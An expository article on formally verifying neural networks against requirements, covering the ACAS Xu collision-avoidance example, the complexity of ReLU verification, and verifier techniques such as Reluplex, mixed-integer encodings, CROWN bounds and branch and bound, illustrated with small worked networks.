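# Formally verifying machine learning models against requirements, and what to do when a requirement fails

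## What it means to verify a trained model against a requirement

Formally verifying a machine learning model means trying to prove that the trained model meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set, or else finding an input on which it fails. Computer scientists first developed such methods for handwritten programs. In machine learning, researchers apply them mostly to neural networks, and the interest comes from aviation, driving and medicine, where one rare wrong output can kill someone. Early tools could handle networks with ten or twenty neurons in a single hidden layer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that proved properties of networks with 300 neurons, and since 2020 developers of such programs have compared them in a yearly competition.

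A requirement states what the model must do, in the language of the application. For example, the model must not tell an aircraft that its path is clear when another aircraft is coming straight at it. A property is a mathematical statement, derived from the requirement, about the model's outputs for all inputs in some set. A verifier is a program that checks properties, and it has no access to what the engineers meant by them.

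### Tests, proofs and a very small network

A test runs the model on one input and compares the output with the expected one. The result shows only whether the model is correct on that input, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. A neural network's inputs are usually lists of real numbers, so even a narrow range contains infinitely many inputs. More tests give a better estimate of how often the model fails, but they cannot show that it never does.

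A proof is possible because the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, no longer change once training ends. The network is then a definite function f from inputs to outputs, which can be written as a formula, though the formula may be enormous. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), gives its form. Each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, adds a fixed vector and applies a simple "activation function" to the result, and the network applies these layers one after another. The usual activation function in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

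Bollig gives a toy example with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. With one choice of weights the network computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. With another choice it computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

and it is much harder to see what that is. Bollig tries three inputs: (3, 2) gives 3.049, (4, 9) gives 9.026 and (4, 93) gives 92.79. It looks like the maximum again, slightly blurred. Suppose, then, that the requirement is for the output to stay within 0.5 of the larger input whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 100. All three tests pass. But the input (10, 0) gives 10.853, and the requirement fails.

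A smaller set of inputs gives the opposite result. If 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 10, the third neuron outputs zero and the other two pass their values through unchanged, so the formula simplifies to 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂, which never differs from x₂ by more than 0.07. This arithmetic covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. Verifiers automate this kind of argument for networks far too large to work through on paper.

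### The question and its possible answers

Written generally, the verification question is whether

for all x in X, P(f(x)) holds,

where X is the set of inputs under consideration and P is the condition on the output. Verifiers usually work on the reverse question: is there an x in X for which P(f(x)) is false? Such an x is a counterexample. If there is none, the property is true, so an answer to either question answers both. The reversal does explain a habit of the literature that confuses newcomers. Result tables often print "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable: no counterexample exists) where the property holds, and "SAT" where the network breaks it.

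A verifier can return one of three verdicts. "Proved" means the property holds for every input in X, and "violated" means at least one input in X breaks it. "Unknown" means the verifier could not establish either result, perhaps because it ran out of time or its calculations were too coarse. The network may or may not satisfy the property in that case.

The yearly competition's scoring rules roughly show how much each verdict is worth. In 2026, a correct "proved" or "violated" earned 10 points, an unknown earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce its counterexample. This is reasonable because anyone can run the network on a counterexample and look at the output, while a proof has no such quick check.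 *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes verifiers that write out their proofs for a separate, simpler program to check, though that program has to be trustworthy too.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every property of the class it handles. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Useful sound but incomplete methods compute a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on X. If the whole range is acceptable, the property is proved. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the network may never produce the unacceptable values.

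A complete method continues from there by splitting the problem into cases, which can take a very long time. Each ReLU is either active (passing its value on) or inactive (outputting zero), so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 neurons, that is a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues proved that the decision problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Good verifiers usually avoid checking most of the combinations. When they cannot, even a complete verifier reaches its time limit and returns "unknown".

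A proof that a verification method is sound may not cover the software that implements it. Katz and colleagues proved that the rules of their method are sound and complete, but for speed they ran it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a limited number of digits. They added safeguards against accumulated rounding error but said that these do not guarantee soundness.

### ACAS Xu

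The field's standard real-world example is an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These systems are the last layer of protection against mid-air collisions, after flight planning and air traffic control, and they matter most in the final minute before a possible impact. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) uses the customary names "ownship" for the aircraft that carries the system and "intruder" for the one it must avoid. ACAS X is the newer family of these systems, now an international standard, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft.

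The ACAS Xu networks were built to solve a storage problem. The system's designers had computed in advance a score for every possible advisory in each of a vast number of situations, and stored the scores in a table. The table for horizontal manoeuvres took up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers cut the number of situations by a factor of 180, to 120 million, but the table still needed over 2 gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the practical target for older avionics at under 120 megabytes. In 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained one large network to reproduce the scores in a thousandth of the space. Running it took fifty times as long as a table lookup, so the developers replaced it with 45 small networks, only one of which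 runs at a time.

The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose safe vertical separation (nine values) determine which network runs. In the early prototype that Katz and colleagues verified, each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. It takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

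Compression did no harm by the usual tests. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at 1.27 in 10,000 with the single large network, compared with 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. They cautioned that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state and suggested formal proof as the next step. The average risk over many encounters can fall even if the system still steers aircraft into danger in certain encounter geometries. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) later reported such encounters.

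### One requirement, turned into a property

The engineers behind ACAS Xu supplied several requirements. One of them, known as property 3, is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. To make this a property, someone has to define "directly ahead" and "towards" in numbers. The table compares the ranges that Katz and colleagues give with the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Bak and Tran take this domain from the networks' training ranges. Property 3 sets only lower limits on the speeds, so the upper limits come from the operating domain.

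| Input | Range in property 3 | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Angle to intruder, from ownship's heading | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | −π to π |
| Intruder's heading, relative to ownship's | 3.10 rad to π | −π to π |
| Ownship speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

The middle column is the set X. The condition P is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five scores. A counterexample would be any five input values within those ranges for which no turn scores lower than "clear of conflict". The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three run when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before vertical separation is lost. They are presumably excluded because carrying straight on is sensible then.

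Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks. The proof covers every point in X, which is about one forty-millionth of the operating domain by volume, so 1.5 million encounters drawn evenly from the whole domain would probably miss it. But the property is much narrower than the sentence it came from. It does not cover an intruder 2,000 feet ahead. The relative heading runs from −π to π, and both ends mean "exactly opposite", so the condition includes intruders that deviate slightly to one side and excludes their mirror images. At these speeds the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, which puts them less than one second apart, and the system updates its advice only once a second. The proof therefore rules out a grossly wrong output at a moment when a turn would hardly help any more.

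Other properties are much broader. Property 7 forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. It applies to one network and covers that network's entire operating domain, and Reluplex timed out on it.

For many models, nobody can write a requirement like property 3. Bollig gives the example of an image classifier for animals. Verifying that it recognises dogs would require a mathematical definition of a picture of a dog, and anyone who had that definition would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore often verify local robustness, which means that the classifier's answer stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of one example. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate.

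Robustness is easy to state for any classifier, which largely explains its popularity, but it is a weak requirement. If the classifier mislabels the example itself, robustness only means that it makes the same mistake on everything nearby. The distance that defines "nearby" may also not correspond to anything that matters in use. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson note in the University of York guidance *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* that, for a self-driving car, robustness to changes in image contrast is less meaningful than robustness to changes in the weather.

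### Where the chain can break

Getting from a requirement to a safe system takes several steps, and a correct proof secures only one of them. Another step is translating the requirement from words into numbers, which can lose most of its content, as Property 3 showed. No verifier can check that translation, and Ashmore and colleagues ask for it to be done by people who know both the application and the technology.

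Translating real things into input numbers can also fail in the opposite way, by including numbers that match nothing real. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that a network receives as 0.0 or 1.0. Verification takes a great deal of computation when many such inputs are limited to exactly those two values, so users commonly allow everything from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which will never occur.

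Property 3 concerns a single output, while a collision results from a series of outputs and the aircraft's response to each. Bak and Tran's central point is that the aircraft can still collide even when the networks satisfy every property about single outputs. Establishing safety requires analysing the closed loop, meaning the model together with the system it controls, where each output affects the next input.

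Finally, the verifier usually reasons about exact real numbers, while the deployed program rounds. Even the order in which a computer adds three numbers can change the sum slightly. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who found inputs on which the running program violated a property that a verifier had proved for the idealised network. Rounding has also caused problems in the competition, where earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only approximately. Under that rule, two tools could return opposite verdicts on one property and both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that since 2026 the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. They concede that borderline cases will still depend on the software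 that runs the network.

### After a violation

If the chain holds and the verdict is "violated", engineers can change the model. Katz and colleagues expected this to happen through retraining after they found that an ACAS Xu network disagreed with its lookup table. Engineers can also revise the requirement, if the behaviour that violates it turns out to be acceptable. Or they can leave the model alone and handle the failure outside it. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, using a small table of corrections that overrides a collision-avoidance network wherever it errs.

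## How a verifier proves or refutes a property

The small network from Bollig's notes became easy to check once its inputs lay in a range where each ReLU either always output zero or always passed its input through unchanged. All the verifiers in this section try to reach that situation. They differ mainly in how much they can work out about a ReLU before they have to consider its two cases separately.

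An even smaller network will serve as the example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

A neuron receives z and outputs h. The property is that y ≥ −0.25 for every input in the square.

### A patchwork of linear functions

The function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) is a straight line in each of its two phases, inactive for negative z and active for positive z. If every neuron's phase is known, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output is a linear function of its inputs (plus a constant). The inputs that lead to a given combination of phases form a region with flat sides, because each phase amounts to a linear inequality. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with one linear function on each region.

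In the example, z₁ is never negative, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ on the whole square. z₂ changes sign across the diagonal. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the second neuron outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative here, so the lowest possible output is 0 and the property holds with a margin. Two neurons allow four combinations of phases, but only two are needed to cover this square.

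Finding the lowest value of a linear function on a flat-sided region is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. A verifier could in principle solve one linear program per region, but there are too many regions for this to be practical.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem belongs to NP if a proposed solution to it can be checked quickly. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. Katz and colleagues argued that verification is hard by translating logic formulas from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into networks. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and". Each clause joins three entries with "or", where each entry is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula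 true.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The negation of a is then 1 − a, and the clause "a or b or c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

This equals 0 if all three variables are 0, and 1 otherwise. The ReLU keeps the value at exactly 1 even when two or three of the variables are true. The network's output is the sum over all clauses. For the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c)" it is

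1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) + 1 − ReLU(a − b + c − 1),

and the formula has a solution exactly when some input made of zeros and ones gives the output 2. Anyone with a fast verifier could ask it whether the network ever outputs 2, and would have a fast method for 3-SAT.

Network inputs are real numbers, so an input of 0.5 can count as both true and false. In the contradictory formula "(a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a)", both clauses evaluate to 1 at a = 0.5, and the output is 2. To prevent this, Katz and colleagues gave each input an extra output, ReLU(ε − a) + ReLU(a − 1 + ε) for some small ε, and required it to lie between 0 and ε. This was supposed to force every input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that it still allows a = 0.5, where the expression is 0. They instead used ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½, which is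 zero only at a = 0 and a = 1, and the translation then works.

The other half of the original proof, that the problem lies in NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but a guessed real number can have infinitely many digits, and they gave no limit on its length. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phases of the neurons, which leaves a linear program whose solution is a counterexample of limited length. Their 2022 proof therefore establishes the result claimed in 2017.

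This second proof also shows that the difficulty lies in choosing the ReLU phases. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes only polynomial time, however many inputs there are. But Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three different values.

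The lack of a quick check for proofs also has a theoretical reason. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), proving that the output stays within given limits is co-NP-complete, and nobody knows a general way to write short proofs for such problems. Wurm encodes a formula with m clauses as a network with two hidden layers that counts how many clauses are true. Rounding a real-valued input to zeros and ones never lowers the output, so the output never exceeds m − 1 exactly when the formula has no solution.

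NP-completeness is a worst-case result. Trained networks do not normally encode logic puzzles, and many of their neurons never change phase on a limited set of inputs. NP-completeness is therefore a poor guide to how long a verifier will take on a particular network.

### Reluplex and its successor Marabou

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for solving linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and repairs violated limits one at a time. Reluplex does the same, but it gives each ReLU neuron two variables, its input z and its output h, and temporarily allows values that violate h = max(0, z).

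To check the example property, Reluplex would look for an input with y ≤ −0.25. Every variable starts at 0, so y is too high. The procedure sets y to −0.25, which raises h₂ to 0.25 because y = h₁ − h₂. Now h₂ no longer matches z₂, which is still 0. Raising z₂ to 0.25 fixes this, but it also raises x₁ and z₁ to 0.25 while h₁ is still 0. Raising h₁ to match z₁ then pushes h₂ up to 0.5. This puts h₂ 0.25 above z₂ again, and the steps repeat with the same gap each time.

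After five attempts to repair the same neuron, the 2017 implementation split the problem into two cases. If the second neuron is active, y = 2x₂, so y ≤ −0.25 requires x₂ ≤ −0.125, which is outside the square. If it is inactive, y = x₁ + x₂, which cannot be negative. Neither case allows a counterexample, so the property holds.

A general-purpose logic solver that treats every ReLU as "active or inactive" from the start may end up trying every combination, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains. Reluplex instead puts off splitting on a neuron, and often never has to do it. When it does split, the split narrows the possible values of other neurons and may settle their phases too. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs eliminated the rest. To prove property 3, which concerns an intruder straight ahead, Reluplex needed 52,080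 splits over 42 ACAS Xu networks. This is an average of 1,240 splits per network, compared with 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases in theory.

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex and has since replaced its core. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the new default procedure, DeepSoI. It adds up how far each neuron is from obeying its ReLU and tries to reduce the total to zero. If the total reaches zero, the current values describe a real run of the network and are therefore a counterexample. In the example, the total cannot fall below 0.25 as long as y ≤ −0.25. DeepSoI also estimates which neuron has the largest effect on the total, and Marabou splits on that neuron next.

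Some verifiers, including Marabou, can write out a proof for a separate program to check. The proof is a tree with one branch for each case in the search. Each branch ends with a set of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. For the active case above, the constraints combine into 2x₂ ≤ −0.25, which contradicts x₂ ≥ 0. The checker only has to do the arithmetic, but a search that splits into many cases produces a long proof.

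### One ReLU as a mixed-integer constraint

Another exact method is to write the whole problem as a mixed-integer program and solve it with an existing optimiser. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes each ReLU with one such variable, a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. Given limits l < 0 and u > 0 on the neuron's input z, so that l ≤ z ≤ u, the encoding consists of four inequalities.

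| Inequality | With a = 1 | With a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 |
| h ≥ z | h ≥ z | h ≥ z |
| h ≤ u·a | h ≤ u | h ≤ 0 |
| h ≤ z − l·(1 − a) | h ≤ z | h ≤ z − l |
| Together | h = z, and z ≥ 0 | h = 0, and z ≤ 0 |

Only neurons that could be either active or inactive within their bounds need this treatment. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and h = 0. Tjeng and colleagues call neurons in these two cases stable and the others unstable. In the example, the first neuron is stable. The second has l = −1 and u = 1, so the last two inequalities become h₂ ≤ a and h₂ ≤ z₂ + 1 − a.

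The optimiser searches for the lowest y. It first drops the whole-number condition and lets a be any value between 0 and 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 0 it can then choose a = ½, a half-active neuron, which permits h₂ = 0.5 and y = −0.5. No real run of the network produces this, so −0.5 is only a lower limit on y, and it is too low to prove y ≥ −0.25. The optimiser then solves the cases a = 1 and a = 0 separately. The minimum is 0 in both, so the property holds.

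This method's speed depends heavily on l and u, since tighter limits leave fewer neurons unstable. Tjeng and colleagues start with quick, rough limits and compute tighter ones only where these could still settle a neuron's phase. They also compute the limits over only the small set of inputs being checked. Without this restriction, the average time per image for a classifier of handwritten digits rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, and the average number of cases from about 2 to 650. Using both techniques, they verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, most of which were stable. The number of unstable neurons on the chosen input set is therefore a better guide to how hard a network is to verify than the network's size.

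*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) also strengthens the constraints, by giving the tightest possible description of a single ReLU in terms of the inputs that feed it. This description takes exponentially many inequalities, but a fast routine picks out the ones that matter as the optimiser runs. In the example, adding one of these inequalities, h₂ ≤ x₁, raises the first lower limit from −0.5 to 0 without trying the two values of a.

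### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic is the way to compute the limits l and u that takes the least computation. A verifier starts with the range of each input and works out the range of each neuron, layer by layer. This is the simplest form of bound propagation.

With both inputs between 0 and 1, z₁ lies between 0 and 2 and z₂ between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. These ranges guarantee only that y = h₁ − h₂ is at least 0 − 1 = −1. The property requires y to be at least −0.25, so the verifier returns "unknown".

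The bound of −1 is correct, but no input produces a value close to it, because h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1. Interval arithmetic does not account for this conflict because it treats the two neurons as if they could have different inputs, and this kind of error tends to grow with every layer. The method is exact for the values that enter the first layer of neurons, where each input appears only once in each sum. In later layers, it is mainly useful as a very fast way to identify neurons that are certain to be stable. LeCates and Wu (2026) use it this way in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, as a first pass before a more precise method.

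### Linear relaxation: CROWN and DeepPoly

The more precise method keeps a formula for each neuron instead of a pair of numbers. Two research groups arrived at it under the names CROWN and DeepPoly, and LeCates and Wu treat the two as equivalent. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN. It replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one that never lies below the function and one that never lies above it:

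α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the second neuron in the example, it runs from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is a free choice.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound on y = h₁ − h₂, it needs a lower bound on h₁, which counts positively, and an upper bound on h₂, which counts negatively. The first neuron is stable, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. Putting both in gives

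y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

In a deeper network, the same substitution repeats layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The resulting formula is lowest on a box when each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower end and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper end. Here that is x₁ = x₂ = 0, which gives the bound y ≥ −0.5. The optimiser found the same limit with a half-active neuron, but this calculation needed no optimiser. The bound is tighter than the interval bound because x₁ appears in both terms and partly cancels. Zhang and colleagues reported computing bounds for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

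A lower bound of −0.5 still doesn't prove that y ≥ −0.25, so the verdict remains "unknown". The formula is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = 0, so that input is a good place to look for a violation. Running the network on it gives y = 0, which satisfies the property. If the property had been y ≥ 0.25, the same run would have refuted it.

#### What α does

In the formula above, α never appears, because only the upper line for h₂ came into play. No choice of α can improve the −0.5. It matters for a different question about the same network: is y never more than 2x₂? That means showing that 2x₂ − y = x₂ − x₁ + h₂ is never negative. This time h₂ counts positively, the lower line h₂ ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) applies, and the bound becomes

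2x₂ − y ≥ (1 − α)(x₂ − x₁).

On the square, this can be as low as −(1 − α). Setting α = 0 gives a lower bound of −1, which is inconclusive, while α = 1 gives a bound of 0, which proves the property.

CROWN sets each slope α by a rule of thumb. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes with gradient methods, much as training adjusts a network's weights. A network with thousands of unstable neurons has thousands of slopes, and the best value for each depends on the others, so the search may well miss the best combination. The resulting bounds may be looser than necessary, but they are still sound, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

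### Branch and bound

When the relaxation is too coarse, a verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and computes new bounds for each. If the bounds prove the property for a case, that case is closed. If running the network on an input finds a counterexample, the search ends with "violated". Any other case is split again. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a procedure of this type, with its own way of bounding and splitting. An optimiser that tries a = 0 and a = 1 also works this way.

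A verifier can split on a neuron's phase. In the example, only the second neuron is unstable, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer needs the upper line. Bound propagation gives y = 2x₂ ≥ 0 in the first case and y = x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 in the second, which proves the property.

A verifier can also cut the range of an input. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0.5 narrows the range of z₂ on both sides, which brings the two lines closer to the ReLU. On the right half, the relaxation now gives y ≥ −1/6, which is enough to prove the property there. On the left half it gives only y ≥ −1/3, so the verifier cuts that half again at x₂ = 0.5, which finishes the proof. This takes three boxes, whereas splitting on a neuron took two cases. Cutting inputs works well when there are few of them, as in ACAS Xu, which has five, but it is impractical for images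 with thousands of pixels. When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, by default it cuts input ranges if there are ten or fewer inputs and splits on neurons if there are more.

#### What β does

Splitting on a phase creates a difficulty that the first property did not show, because bound propagation still takes the minimum over the whole square, including the half where the case does not apply. Suppose the verifier had fixed α at 0 when checking whether y ≤ 2x₂, and had to split. In the case x₁ ≤ x₂, the second neuron is inactive, so h₂ = 0 and 2x₂ − y = x₂ − x₁, which is not negative. But bound propagation returns −1, the minimum of x₂ − x₁ over the whole square.

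The remedy is to build the condition of the case into the formula. The verifier adds the term β(x₁ − x₂), with β zero or positive. Wherever x₁ ≤ x₂ this term is zero or negative, so the sum is still a valid lower bound there:

2x₂ − y ≥ (x₂ − x₁) + β(x₁ − x₂) = (1 − β)(x₂ − x₁).

The right-hand side is at least −|1 − β| everywhere on the square. At β = 0 this bound is −1 again, which is too weak to prove the case, but at β = 1 it is 0, which is enough. β is a Lagrange multiplier. Each split on a neuron adds its own multiplier, and the verifier adjusts all of them together with the slopes.

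α sets the relaxation of a neuron whose phase is still open, and β enforces a phase once a split has fixed it. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after both. According to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it combines such bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. For smaller networks, it can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer optimiser. Another entrant, NeuralSAT, uses a search method from logic solvers. When a combination of phases proves impossible, it records the reason to avoid the same conflict in other branches.

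Branch and bound over phases is complete for ReLU networks, since at worst it splits on every unstable neuron and solves a linear problem in each case. But every split can double the number of cases, so most recent work tries to resolve cases earlier or avoid creating them.

### Cutting down the number of cases

#### Clipping away what is already proved

A failed bound usually still proves the property for some of the inputs. In the example, the relaxation gave y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5. This bound is at least −0.25 wherever x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 0.5, which covers 23/24 of the square. Only a triangle near (0, 0) remains unproven, but a standard verifier discards this partial result and splits the full square.

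*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) keeps it. Its simpler technique, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest one that still contains every undecided input. For the triangle, that box has x₁ between 0 and 1/2 and x₂ between 0 and 1/6. On this box, z₂ ranges only from −1/6 to 1/2, so the upper line for h₂ fits more closely and the relaxation gives y ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.125. The lowest value of this bound on the box is −0.125, so the verifier proves the property without splitting.

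In a deep network, a smaller box also narrows the ranges of the intermediate neurons. Verifiers normally compute these ranges only once, at the start, because fully recalculating them for every case would take too long. Zhou and colleagues keep the linear formulas from the first pass and re-evaluate them on the smaller box. In one of their examples, this takes 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation. Their second technique, complete clipping, uses a multiplier β, as above, to include the leftover inequality directly in the bound of each important neuron. For a single inequality, sorting a list of candidate values gives the exact best β.

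On the ACAS Xu benchmark, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. On lsnc, a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, it removed 96% of the cases, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On a third benchmark, nn4sys, it halved the number of cases but took almost twice as long, while relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping. Reducing the number of cases saves time only if clipping adds little work to each one. The gain is clearest on very hard problems. One task, on the stability of a simulated quadrotor, took 29 hours with complete clipping and was still unfinished after three days without clipping.

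#### Reusing conflicts from earlier questions

Engineers usually query a verifier more than once. For example, they try one distance after another to find the largest distance from an input within which a classifier's output stays the same. The verifier normally starts each query from scratch, even though the network is the same.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reuse results from one query in the next. Whenever the search rules out a case, the verifier stores the combination of phases that cannot produce a violation, such as neuron 4 active and neuron 9 inactive. In the next query, a logic solver uses the stored combinations to rule out matching cases immediately. It can also deduce phases. In this example, if neuron 4 is active, any violation must have neuron 9 active too.

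Reusing conflicts is sound only if the new query covers a subset of the old query's inputs and looks for a subset of its violations. What is impossible on one set of inputs is also impossible on any subset, but may be possible on a larger set. A search for the largest safe distance can therefore reuse conflicts when it moves to a smaller distance, but not to a larger one. Elsaleh and colleagues built the method into Marabou and measured speed-ups of up to 1.9 times.

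#### Bounding several neurons together

CROWN's two lines describe each neuron only in terms of its own z. In the example, that is why the relaxation allows h₂ to be 0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where it is really 0. No choice of lines for single neurons can get past this limit, which researchers call the convex relaxation barrier. Inequalities that involve several neurons can. One that holds here is

h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2.

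The right-hand side equals x₁, so this is the inequality h₂ ≤ x₁ from the mixed-integer encoding, written in terms of the pre-activations z₁ and z₂. It gives y ≥ z₁ − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = x₂ ≥ 0, again without a split.

Useful inequalities of this kind are hard to find among thousands of neurons, since generating them for the whole network takes too long. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generate them for only a few neurons. They choose these neurons with the rules verifiers use to pick the next neuron to split on, reasoning that these rules already identify where single-neuron bounds are weakest. With this addition, Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on digit classifiers than it did alone, in 17% less time. This shows that the added step helps, but not that the result would beat other tools.

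### Tree ensembles and attention layers

Tree ensembles, such as random forests, add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree compares one input feature at a time with a fixed threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The ensemble's output is therefore constant on boxes of inputs, so a verifier has no slopes to bound. It can easily check one tree by going through every leaf that the input set reaches. But 100 trees with 32 leaves each have up to 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although no single input can reach most of these combinations. Adding up the lowest reachable leaf value of every tree gives a sound lower bound. As with interval arithmetic, this bound can be loose, because the trees may reach their lowest leaves on different inputs. Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound also work for tree ensembles, but they branch on which side of a threshold an input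 falls instead of on ReLU phases.

The exact methods of this section do not work on attention layers, the central part of the transformer networks behind language models. These layers multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, and they apply the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers xᵢ into shares e^(xᵢ)/(e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ)). Neither operation consists of straight pieces, so no finite number of splits makes the network linear. A verifier can still use linear bounds, which enclose a curved function between two lines. It can tighten these bounds by splitting the function's input range and enclosing each part separately, though some gap always remains.

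Kaulen and colleagues list tools that accept transformers, including α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List. PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, Zhou and colleagues proved 61% of the properties with clipping and 59% without it.

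## What comparisons and tests of the verifiers show

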